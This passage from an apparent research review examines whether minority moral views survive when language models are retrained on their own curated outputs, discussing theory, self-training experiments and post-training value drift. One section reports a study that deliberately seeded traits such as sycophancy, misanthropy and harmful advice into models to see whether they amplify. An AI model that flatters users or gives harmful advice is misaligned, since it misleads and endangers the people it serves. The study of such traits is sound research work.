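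This condition guarantees survival, but a view that fails it may still survive if the majority only slightly prefers the rival view. Once a view is very rare, each round multiplies its share by q exp(Δ) + (1 − q) exp(−Δ′), where Δ′ is how much more reward the majority gives the rival view. If the majority almost never picks the minority view, the second term is close to zero, and the view needs a Δ of at least ln(1/q) to survive. If the two gaps are equal, a view whose supporters' preference governs 10% of selections dies out when the gap is below ln 9, or about 2.2.

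Pool size matters too, since a rater can't pick a view that no candidate answer expresses. When a view is very rare, even raters who always pick it when they can will multiply its share by at most K, the number of candidates. If these raters make 10% of the selections and the majority never picks the view, it can't last unless pools contain more than ten answers. With pools of two, the two views can't coexist unless they are exactly tied, because whichever wins more than half of the comparisons between them eventually takes over. This is a serious limitation, since developers often collect preferences by comparing answers in pairs.

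The table applies these formulas to preferences of different sizes. The last column assumes very large pools and a gap of 3 on both sides, which means each side picks its own view about 95% of the time.

| Selections that use the minority's reward | Gap that guarantees survival | Pool size needed if the majority never picks the view | Long-run share with gaps of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | more than 5 | 17% |
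| 10% | 2.3 | more than 10 | 5.8% |
| 5% | 3.0 | more than 20 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 4.6 | more than 100 | 0% |

The smaller a minority is, therefore, the more distinctive its views must be to survive selection. Even if Swedes who condemn abortion made 5% of the selections, matching their share of the public, gaps of 3 would leave their view with only 0.3% of the answers. People with milder objections would fare even worse, because they would more often accept the majority's answer.

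The proof also assumes that answers outside the two favoured groups lose share in every round. A balanced answer could break this assumption. Suppose two camps have equal influence and almost never pick each other's view. If each camp picks its own one-sided answer over the balanced one less than two-thirds of the time, the balanced answer spreads and eventually replaces both one-sided answers. The model would then have Overton pluralism, because its answer sets out both views, but it would no longer endorse either. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest treating such a compromise as a third favoured group.

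### Experiments with alternating rewards

Falahati and colleagues tested alternation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They retrained an image generator for 25 rounds, using rewards that each favoured one class. When they used two rewards equally often, the entropy of the classes (using natural logarithms) was 1.10. When they used one of the two rewards for 10% of selections, the entropy was 0.01, no better than the 0.03 from a single reward. A model that kept the two classes at 10% and 90% would have had an entropy of 0.33.

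Even at 30%, the measured entropy was only 0.04, so one class must have made up more than 99% of the images. A 30/70 split would have an entropy of 0.61. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when the rewards are far enough apart, but it shows that giving a minority a regular turn can fail to protect it.

Another image experiment used three reward models that score pictures differently. When the developers left one out, the variance of its scores fell to roughly the level seen with a single reward. Alternating between rewards therefore protects the preferences that a developer includes, but a group whose preference is missing benefits little from the diversity of the others.

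In the text experiment, a small GPT-2-style model trained for 20 rounds with two target lengths, each used for half of the selections. The model did not settle on a single compromise length, and the further apart the targets were, the more varied its output lengths remained.

They then ran 30 rounds of training on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. In each round, the model wrote 500 responses, from which they selected using a helpfulness reward, a safety reward or an even mix of the two. Training on helpfulness alone made the model less safe, and training on safety alone made it less helpful. The even mix kept both scores competitive. It also preserved more varied wording. About 60% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 47–49% under either reward alone. Perplexity on text held back from training rose by roughly 6 points under the mix and by 8 to 9 under a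 single reward.

Both text experiments gave the two preferences equal influence, so they provide little evidence about minority views. Length is also a poor proxy for moral conviction, and helpfulness and safety are not rival positions, since one answer can be both helpful and safe. The Qwen result is good evidence that mixed selection limits damage to a real language model, but the researchers didn't measure whether any moral view survived.

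### Linked models and changing preferences

Models also learn from one another, as Olmo 3 did from DeepSeek R1. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that each train partly on the other's outputs. Adding more human-selected data raises the average reward for an isolated model but can lower it for linked models.

In one worked example, human-selected captions push a text model in a direction that should raise its reward, but a linked image model's response reverses the effect. With the example's numbers, however, repeated retraining would drive the models away from the stable point that the analysis describes, which weakens the example. In a separate simulation, adding human-selected data to one model reduced the other's reward when the link between them was strong. If the same holds for moral answers, a developer who adds dissenting answers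 to one model can't assume that this will help the dissenting view in every model connected to it.

People's preferences may also change as they read what models write. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences move slightly towards the model's average output in every round. When the model trains only on its own selected outputs, an item with a large enough early lead in both the model and users' preferences eventually takes over completely. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes went from about 10% of images to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats took over instead when users initially preferred them.

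Preferences in that experiment moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so selection by a nearly fixed reward probably explains most of the result. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data in each round leads to the same outcome from any starting point. At the settings in their experiment, the proof applies only if fewer than one in ten billion examples are synthetic, although the mix of classes also stayed close to even in a test with 10% synthetic data.

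If moral preferences changed in this way, the loss would be harder to detect. Suppose people who condemn abortion gradually adopt the majority answer after reading it many times. The view could then disappear from both the model's answers and the public, while the difference between its share in each stayed near zero.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Most of these proofs assume that each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of selected answers. Real fine-tuning often moves a model only part of the way toward that distribution, which slows the loss of minority views. Sampling noise speeds it up. A view with a stable share of 0.3% would appear, on average, less than once in 100 answers about abortion, so it could easily disappear by chance even when developers alternate between rewards.

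Fixed rewards are also unrealistic, because developers may retrain a reward model on comparisons between the latest model's answers. If none of those answers condemn abortion, the comparisons provide no direct evidence of how raters would score one that did. Developers who notice the loss can also change the reward or add examples from elsewhere, which the theory of a fixed loop doesn't include.

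The hardest assumption to satisfy may be that the developer knows which groups exist. Alternation needs a separate reward for each group and a decision about how often to use each one. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) instead treats differences between raters as random noise around one shared reward. That may be reasonable when people judge which of two summaries reads better, but it poorly describes the 5% of Swedes who condemn abortion, who are unlikely to be making random errors about a standard they share with everyone else.

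Whether the view survives can depend on which of these descriptions the developer chooses. If 5% of raters favour condemnation and the developer pools all comparisons, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 19, or 2.9, and one round of large-pool selection cuts the view's share from 5% to 0.3%. If the developer instead trains separate rewards for the majority and the minority, uses the minority's reward for 5% of selections, and finds a gap of 5 in each group's favour, the view's share settles at 4.4%.

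A developer who uses separate rewards must still decide how finely to divide people. Catholics, Muslims and secular critics may condemn abortion for different reasons. If the developer split the 5% into five equal groups, each would determine only 1% of selections, and the gap that guarantees survival would rise from 3.0 to 4.6. Each group would also have to rate its own answer that far above every other answer, including those of the other four groups that condemn abortion.

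## Experiments that train models repeatedly on their own outputs

In theory, a model trained on its own outputs can lose a minority view by chance when samples are small, or because selection and low-temperature sampling push it out. Several teams have repeatedly trained real language models on their own outputs, for up to 20 rounds, and tracked political slant, personality traits or gender stereotypes. Literature searches found no such experiment that tracks the share of a model's answers expressing a particular moral view, so these results apply to the loss of minority moral views mostly by analogy.

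### Political slant in GPT-2

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported an early positive result. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among outlets rated left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. The model then made a synthetic copy of each article by continuing its headline and each 64-token block of its text. They trained the next model only on those copies and repeated the process for ten rounds. A classifier labelled every copy as left, centre or right.

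After fine-tuning on the balanced human articles, 53.7% of the model's output leaned right. This rose to 67.6% by the sixth round and then levelled off, while centrist articles stayed around 35%. That leaves about 11% for left-leaning articles at the start and almost nothing at the peak, although they made up a third of the human data.

Most of this loss came before self-training began. Only about 5% of GPT-2's articles leaned left before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on balanced human-written articles raised this to about 11%, still far below a third. Self-training then reversed most of this increase.

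Wang and colleagues also generated text deterministically, with no random sampling. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which two-thirds of a set of look-alike photographs are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor". A model that always gives the most likely label would label them all "nurse", while one that samples its labels would keep the ratio. In the paper's language experiments, toxicity and repetition grew as model outputs were fed back into the training data, but both stayed much more stable with sampling than with beam search, which is deterministic. Deterministic generation may therefore explain much of the GPT-2 result, and a loop with ordinary sampling might preserve more left-leaning articles.

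The classifier's labels also become hard to trust as the text deteriorates. By the tenth round, the articles were largely incoherent. Even the first model's version of an NBC article about Donald Trump and immigration repeated "Trump is not retreating on the deportation force" several times. The classifier labeled this version centrist with more than 99% confidence, but the researchers read it as closer to the right.

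Wang and colleagues then tried keeping a random 10% of the real articles in every round and, separately, adding each round's output to all earlier data. With either method, the right-leaning share was about 42% after ten rounds, lower than at the start. Yet in the 2025 conference version, they conclude that bias amplification persists even when developers prevent model collapse. They base this on a second run that began with only centrist articles, in which the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even with 10% real text. But every real article in that run was centrist, so the model was moving closer to its human data.

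They also looked inside the network for separate causes of the changes in political slant and text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed along with slant and 1,033 had weights that changed along with quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 expected by chance. This suggests that slant and quality can change independently, so a developer who monitors only text quality could miss the loss of a viewpoint.

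### Political extremes in senators' tweets

*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to counting views. The researchers used tweets that US senators posted in 2021 and four open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In each of 20 rounds, they picked one of the four models, fine-tuned a fresh copy on a growing pool of tweets and added its output to the pool. Llama-3.3-70B scored the political lean of 250 generated tweets on a scale from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), and the researchers sorted the scores into eight bins.

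The shares of extreme left and extreme right tweets fell, the share of neutral tweets rose, and the share of moderately partisan tweets stayed roughly the same. Nearly all the tweets were still about politics, so the shift was not simply a change of topic. If moral answers changed in the same way, a model would still discuss abortion but would less often call it murder or an absolute right.

Kovač and colleagues also varied the human data from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. When the human tweets leaned strongly either way, the generated tweets moved towards the centre. When the human tweets leaned moderately left, the output moved further left, and when they leaned moderately right, the output ended up on the left. The researchers suggest two tendencies, one towards neutral statements and one towards the left. GPT-2 had moved right, so self-training does not always shift models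 in the same political direction.

In 1,600 training loops on subsets of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, a more varied vocabulary in the human text predicted larger losses of diversity and quality, while more varied meaning and higher-quality writing generally predicted smaller ones. When the models trained on all three sources together, only 3 of 21 significant effects linked a property of one source's text to changes in another's. If views follow the same pattern, plenty of dissent in encyclopedia articles would do little to preserve dissent in tweets.

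Part of the loss of extremes may come from the sampling method. Kovač and colleagues discarded any token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one, which removes rare continuations before the next model can learn from them. Their measurements are too coarse for small minorities. A position with a 1% share would appear in two or three of the 250 tweets on average, and would be missing about 8% of the time. A left–right score also can't separate moral positions that fall at the same point on the scale. The team checked the model judge's quality scores against human ratings, but not its scores for political lean.

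### Seeded traits and the starting point of each round

Developers can start each round of training in two ways. With fresh initialisation, every model starts from the same original checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), so only the generated data carries over between rounds. With continued initialisation, each model starts from the previous round's weights, so changes to the weights also build up. Kovač and colleagues used fresh initialisation.

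Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested both. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated. They first trained models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families to show one of seven traits:

- a mystical, effusive tone, which they call bliss
- superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- misalignment, such as giving harmful advice
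- pessimism about Nvidia's share price

They then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored, from 1 to 100, how strongly the answers to 12 questions showed the trait. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

The first setting used supervised fine-tuning with fresh initialisation, and the models answered requests for advice on personal dilemmas. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Bliss stayed roughly level with larger samples of 250 or 1,000 answers, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 rounds.

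The few cases of growth were hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated each one ten times with the same seeded model but new random seeds. Superstitious optimism grew in none of its ten repeats, and sycophancy grew in five of its ten. When they retrained the seeded model too, none of the traits grew as before. This fits the sampling theory, in which chance matters most when samples are small.

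The second setting simulated generated web pages entering later pretraining data. Models with 1 to 32 billion parameters wrote free-form documents, and fresh copies of the models trained on them. Only 12 of 270 trials (4.4%) showed amplification. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but stayed level or faded with 50. In both settings, growth usually made the answers less coherent. For example, one model scored near the maximum for superstitious optimism by replying almost entirely in good-luck emojis.

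The third setting used DPO, with the latest model's answers preferred and the original model's rejected. With continued initialisation, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, in some runs until they reached an extreme. The answers stayed fairly coherent, although the sentences became very short. With fresh initialisation, traits mostly did not grow, and in the one exception, growth stopped after the second round.

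This kind of DPO could remove a minority view. Suppose the original model condemns abortion in 5% of its answers and the latest model does so in 4%. If the developer pairs their answers at random, the rejected answer alone condemns abortion in 4.8% of pairs, and the preferred answer alone does so in 3.8%. With β = 0.1, ideal preference training on these pairs would cut the latest model's rate of condemnation from 4% to 0.4% in one round. The same calculation predicts almost as large a drop with fresh initialisation, which doesn't fit how the traits behaved in the experiment. The mismatch probably arises because each round of real training changes a model only slightly, and these changes accumulate only when the weights carry over.

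For minority views, the frequent decay of traits matters more than the rare cases of growth. If an uncommon stance were being lost, the first model would take it and later models would gradually stop, so the trait would fall almost to zero. Roe and colleagues designed the study to look for amplification, so they set a threshold for growth but none for decay.

A plausible cause of this decay is that each new model starts from a checkpoint that never had the trait and imitates its predecessor imperfectly. The moral outlook of a small religious community could fade in the same way if a developer taught it to one model, then trained successors from the original checkpoint, each on its predecessor's answers. Fresh initialisation does more to protect views that the original checkpoint already expresses, because every round starts with them intact.

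Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output, suggests the same conclusion. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats each round of self-training as one step of iterated learning. It cites a proof by Ren and colleagues, who set out the idea in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, that repeated self-training steadily strengthens a model's initial biases if the model learns approximately as Bayesian statistics prescribes. A trait that conflicts with those biases should then fade, as many of the seeded traits did. The traits that lasted 20 rounds are harder to explain this way, unless they would have faded later.

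The trait scores are averages over answers, so they are a poor guide to how often a model expresses a view. A model that scores 91 on one answer in ten and 1 on the rest has the same average as a model that scores 10 every time, but only the first ever states the view forcefully. Most of the seven traits are also matters of tone or habit, though misanthropy is perhaps the closest to a moral outlook.

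### Gender stereotypes in biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared how fresh and continued initialisation affected a model's existing gender stereotypes about jobs. They trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly across 28 professions, then on synthetic biographies for five rounds. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, so nearly half of the text was still human-written. In the few-shot version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

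The researchers measured bias by having the model choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap summarises how much the model's accuracy differs between men and women in the same profession. A second metric, SOFA, measures how unevenly the model assigns probability to stereotypes about different genders. The researchers tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

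| Run | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, seeded | Gender gap | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| | MMLU | 42.1 | 42.0 | 39.5 | 35.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| Continued, few-shot | Gender gap | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| | MMLU | 42.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 24.6 |
| Fresh, seeded | Gender gap | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
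| | MMLU | 42.1 | 42.2 | 40.3 | 39.9 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
| Fresh, few-shot | Gender gap | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| | MMLU | 42.1 | 41.5 | 40.7 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 37.3 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias worsens before general ability declines. The first round supports this conclusion, because the gender gap grew in all four runs while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. After that, the continued runs fit it poorly. In the seeded one, the gap hardly changed between rounds 1 and 3 while the MMLU score fell by more than six points. In the few-shot one, the gap ended close to where it started, although the MMLU score had fallen to chance.

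The SOFA results are similar. In the continued seeded run, the score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 over the five rounds. In the continued few-shot run, it stayed at 0.51 in the first round, when MMLU had already fallen by 1.6 points, and ended at 0.71.

The fresh runs support the claim better. Their gender gaps ended about five points higher, while their MMLU scores fell by only three to five points. The bias grew even though each round discarded the previous model's weights, probably because the starting model already had the stereotypes.

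Proskurina and colleagues also cite improving perplexity as a sign that the models still worked well. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, and a model's own text may be easier to predict. They repeatedly trained another model on human biographies only, which is the right control, but their main comparison is with the model after its first training on human text. That comparison can't separate the effect of synthetic data from that of further training.

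The result applies only partly to moral views. In both cases, a common pattern can crowd out a rare one, and male nurses are rare in the data much as opponents of abortion are rare in Sweden. But the gender gap measures a difference in errors at identifying people's occupations from their biographies, and errors can't be counted this way for moral questions, which have no agreed answers. A model could also become worse at recognising male nurses and still argue both sides of a debate about gender roles.

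### Models that rewrite their own prompts

A model can also revise its instructions without any training. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six commercial models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each began with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or stopped. Across 54 runs, Stroganov either gave the models no goal, asked them to make themselves happier, or asked them to make themselves better.

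Whether a model stopped depended more on which model it was than on its goal. The two Claude models stopped in every run, but GPT-4o stopped in only 11%. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through the revisions, although the wording kept changing.

The weights never changed, so deleting the prompt would restore the original model. The values that persisted are also widely shared, and, as Stroganov acknowledges, the analysis covers the prompts' content, not the models' behavior. A prompt that praises honesty doesn't show whether the model would condemn abortion. But the models came from four companies and began with empty prompts, so their agreement probably reflects earlier training. Researchers running a loop experiment therefore have to measure a model's views before the first round,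 or they may blame self-training for uniformity that was already there.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on moral views could begin with 50 questions on which surveys show small minorities, ranging from 1% to 20% of a chosen population. People from that population would write answers in their own words, and researchers would fine-tune one base model on them, keeping each view at its surveyed share. This model would be the common starting point for four versions of the loop:

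- people write new answers in every round
- the model writes the answers, and researchers keep a random sample
- the model writes the answers, and human raters select which to keep
- the model writes the answers, and a model judge selects which to keep

Each version would use the same prompts, number of examples and training method. The researchers would run all four for ten rounds, once with fresh and once with continued initialisation. They would sample at temperature 1 without discarding rare tokens, and give every request its own random seed in every round to avoid the repeated draws that Liu and Han linked to rapid loss.

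The experiment also needs many questions and repeated runs. If each round trains on 200 answers per question, chance alone would typically change the share of a view that starts at 5% of answers by almost five percentage points over ten rounds, so one question in one run would be weak evidence. Averaging over 50 such questions and five runs would reduce this noise to about 0.3 points, provided the views drifted independently.

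To measure endorsement, the researchers would collect 2,000 answers to each question after every round, enough to estimate a 5% share to within about one percentage point. A model would label the answers, and people would check a sample of the labels. The researchers would also ask each model to describe the range of opinion and to make the best case for each minority view. People who hold that view would then judge whether they recognised the case made for it.

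The pattern of results would point to a cause.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Minority views shrink as much with human answers as with the model's own | Post-training in general |
| Average shares hold steady, but individual runs lose some views | Sampling noise |
| Shares fall even when researchers keep a random sample of the model's answers | The model's initial biases or imperfect imitation |
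| Shares fall only when raters or a judge select answers | Selection |
| Shares fall only with continued initialisation | Changes that build up in the weights |

The human-written version would be the most expensive part. It would need 10,000 new answers per round, or 100,000 over ten rounds, even if all five runs shared them. Dropping it after the first few rounds would save money but leave no human data for comparison in the later rounds.

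## Experiments that compare training stages

When a finished model has lost a minority view, its developer needs to know which stage of training removed it. Researchers have tried to find out by asking a model the same questions before and after each stage.

### Models before and after alignment

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues reported initial evidence, from their own experiments and other work, that standard alignment methods such as RLHF reduce distributional pluralism. According to *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), they found that base models reflect human values across countries better than post-trained models do.

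An earlier paper, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), compared GPT-3 models with people on a questionnaire about moral values. DaVinci3, which the researchers believed OpenAI had trained with human feedback, had scores further from the human scores than its predecessor's were. If they were right, training on human ratings may have moved the model away from human values.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared four versions of OLMo-2-7B, from the base model to the final one. Post-training brought the model closer to people's answers on the World Values Survey, but further from them on two other opinion datasets unless the researchers calibrated its output. They had the model state what percentage of people would give each answer. This tests whether a model can estimate how common a minority view is, which it could do without ever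 endorsing that view.

The prompt can also distort these comparisons. Researchers usually question a finished model using a chat template, the fixed formatting that marks whose turn it is, but base models need a different kind of prompt. In *The Price of Format* (2025), raising the temperature increased the variety of answers much less with a full chat template than with a simple prompt. If the prompt changes along with the model, researchers may therefore mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of training.

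### How fine-tuning sets a model's stances

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' values throughout post-training. The researchers drew on PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts about values from people in 75 countries, and chose 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

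One study fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), on two popular datasets. WildChat pairs real users' messages with GPT-3.5's replies. For Alpaca, an older OpenAI model wrote both the instructions and the answers, starting from 175 human-written examples.

The models quickly took on the stances in their training data. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama's answers by 38 percentage points, and most of this change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. Of the examples on the 11 topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so developers can shape a model's values unintentionally.

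The three-way score counts both refusals and balanced discussions as "neutral". In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% resembled refusals and 38% discussed the issue in a balanced way. A model that learns to refuse stops mentioning minority views, while one that learns to give balanced answers may mention them more often. The score is also based on only 250 answers per topic at each point, so a view with a 2% share would appear in about five of them.

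Models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the experiment can't show whether human-written answers would have preserved more views. But models became more neutral after training on one dataset and more supportive after training on the other, so model authorship alone doesn't determine which stance a trained model takes.

### Why preference training often changes little

Bhatia and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned models preference training with DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO is the usual algorithm for RLHF. SimPO resembles DPO but uses no frozen copy of the starting model, and it mostly stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and HH-RLHF, which people labelled.

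The researchers conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no" change in values. The abortion results fit that conclusion, since no stance moved by more than 13 points with UltraFeedback. The climate change results fit it less well, because support for action rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, with almost all of the increase coming from neutral answers.

They attribute the generally small changes to a low "value gap", meaning that the preferred and rejected answers in a pair usually take similar stances. For example, both answers to a question about abortion might be neutral, with one clearer than the other. Training on that pair favours clarity but does not push the model towards condemning or approving of abortion.

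Stances can still shift if they tend to occur with a trait that raters reward or penalize. GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's answers partly for helpfulness, so refusals may have scored badly. Since many neutral answers are refusals, this could explain why the stance on climate change shifted from neutral to supportive, although the researchers didn't test this.

Human feedback can also contain little moral contrast. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how relevant various traits were to the comparisons in three human-labelled datasets. Structured formatting scored 0.71 and ethical considerations 0.19 in general data from chatbot arenas, where users vote between two models' answers. In PRISM, where people asked models about values, formatting scored 0.20 and ethical considerations 0.48. The choice of prompts may therefore matter as much as who labels the answers.

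To widen the value gap, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one set of models to prefer the supportive answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how many percentage points the preferred stance rose in the smaller Llama after fine-tuning on WildChat.

| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
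|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +14 | +81 | −1 |

DPO could override the stances that fine-tuning had set. Bhatia and colleagues say that it moves a model only partway towards a stance that was rare after fine-tuning. That fits the results on immigration but not those on abortion, where a mostly neutral model came to oppose abortion in at least 90% of its answers. Model-written data can evidently spread an uncommon view as well as remove one. But all the preference pairs favoured the same side, so training replaced one nearly uniform stance with another.

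PPO mostly preserved this model's earlier stances, but not those of the models first trained on Alpaca. In those models, training that favored the opposing answers raised opposition to abortion by 35 points and to religion by 50. The paper reports identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so at least one set of these figures is probably wrong.

### Where the variety of answers disappears

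A model's average stance can stay the same while its answers become more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

The Think models, which reason at length before answering, lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning on answers from two teacher models. DPO removed another 4 percentage points and reinforcement learning restored 4. The Instruct models, which learned from a wider range of sources, were 38% below the base model after fine-tuning, then lost another 23 percentage points in DPO and 5 in reinforcement learning. Both ended with little more than a third of the base model's diversity.

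Karouzos and colleagues recommend using several different teachers, and the smaller early loss in the Instruct models supports this. But the Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model, and their data differed in other ways, so the number of teachers may not explain the whole difference. Models wrote the fine-tuning answers for both Think and Instruct, so there is again no comparison with human-written answers.

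The RL-Zero models were trained by reinforcement learning without fine-tuning or DPO, and kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Reinforcement learning is a form of self-training, so models in this family lost much less variety by learning from their own outputs than by imitating other models. The rewards were mainly for mathematics, code and following instructions, so they put little pressure on the models to favor one moral position over another. The RL-Zero models were also much less capable, solving 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the Think model.

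The Think model's answers to PRISM's questions about values became 78% less diverse in meaning. A separate classifier still found more contradiction than agreement among the answers, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was expressing several positions or just being inconsistent. Their measures don't identify which views disappeared.

Other work suggests that no single stage is always responsible. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In one set of models, preference training reduced it from 2.35 after fine-tuning to 2.17 with DPO and 2.19 with PPO. The researchers caution that each stage's effect depends on the training recipe and model size.

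Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the narrowing begins even earlier. They asked the base model Llama 3.1 8B to complete a metaphor about time. Its answers to a plain prompt varied, but when the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." to the start, 87% compared time to a river. The weights had not changed, so the preference must have come from pretraining.

They also fine-tuned this model on LIMA, a small set of mostly human-written answers, with some added metaphors on other topics. The model again favoured a few familiar images. Adding one example of an image it already favoured raised that image's share of its metaphors to 48–92%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, but five to seven copies did.

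If moral answers behave like metaphors, a few dissenting examples in a fine-tuning set may do little to support a view that the base model rarely gives. This is a large extrapolation, and the *Value Drifts* results show that enough data with a clear stance can change a model's moral answers. A preference learned in pretraining also doesn't necessarily come from people, because web pages and other pretraining data can already include text that models wrote.

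### Human and synthetic preferences

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models in which only one model per pair had received RLHF or RLAIF. They simulated populations by raising a model's temperature or by giving it many personas, such as a person of a certain age, home town and occupation.

In one task, each simulated person twice named the colour they associated with a word. In a diverse population, a person's two answers are more similar to each other than to other people's answers, and the researchers scored the size of this difference. Human participants scored 15.8, and every model scored far lower. Alignment lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average.

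The other task asked which of two animals, or of two American politicians, was more similar to a third. From the answers, the researchers estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among people, this probability was 69% for politicians and 43% for animals. Alignment lowered the probability for models by about 8 percentage points, and models generally showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers' alignment work focuses more on political subjects.

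The researchers conclude that training on either human or synthetic preferences flattens diversity, but their experiment can't support this for human preferences. Only one pair, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, tested training on human preferences (RLHF), and they excluded the unaligned Llama from both tasks because it gave too many invalid answers. Every complete pair used synthetic preferences. In two of those pairs, the models came from different developers and shared only a base model, so other differences in fine-tuning could also have affected the results.

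Studies of agreement between raters provide only indirect evidence. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with individual student raters on 59.7% of comparisons and with the majority of three raters on 68.6%. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), agreement between people was 69% on summaries and 70% on helpful replies, while agreement between ChatGPT and people was 63% and 72%. A judge that follows the majority could erase dissent, but higher agreement with the majority doesn't prove that a judge discounts minority views, because majority votes also cancel out careless mistakes.

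Even so, a small difference in labels could matter. If 5% of human raters prefer an answer condemning abortion, 100 independent comparisons will contain about five votes for it. A model judge that always follows the majority will give it none. The human votes imply a finite difference in reward between the two answers, but the judge's unanimous votes imply an unlimited one, so preference training that fit the judge's labels perfectly would remove the view completely.

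### Separating human from model authorship

Training on human data can also narrow the range of moral views a model expresses. If a finished model rarely expresses minority views, that is not evidence that self-training caused the narrowing. A controlled experiment changes only whether the training data came from people or from a model.

Treating the writing of answers and the labelling as separate steps gives four versions of that test.

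| | People label the answers | A model labels the answers |
|---|---|---|
| People write the answers | Effect of post-training on human data | Adds the effect of a model judge |
| A model writes the answers | Adds the effect of model-written answers | Combines both effects |

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formally compares human and AI labelling. Given the same prompt and two answers, a person and an AI judge each have some probability of preferring the first answer. The judge is biased wherever these probabilities differ.

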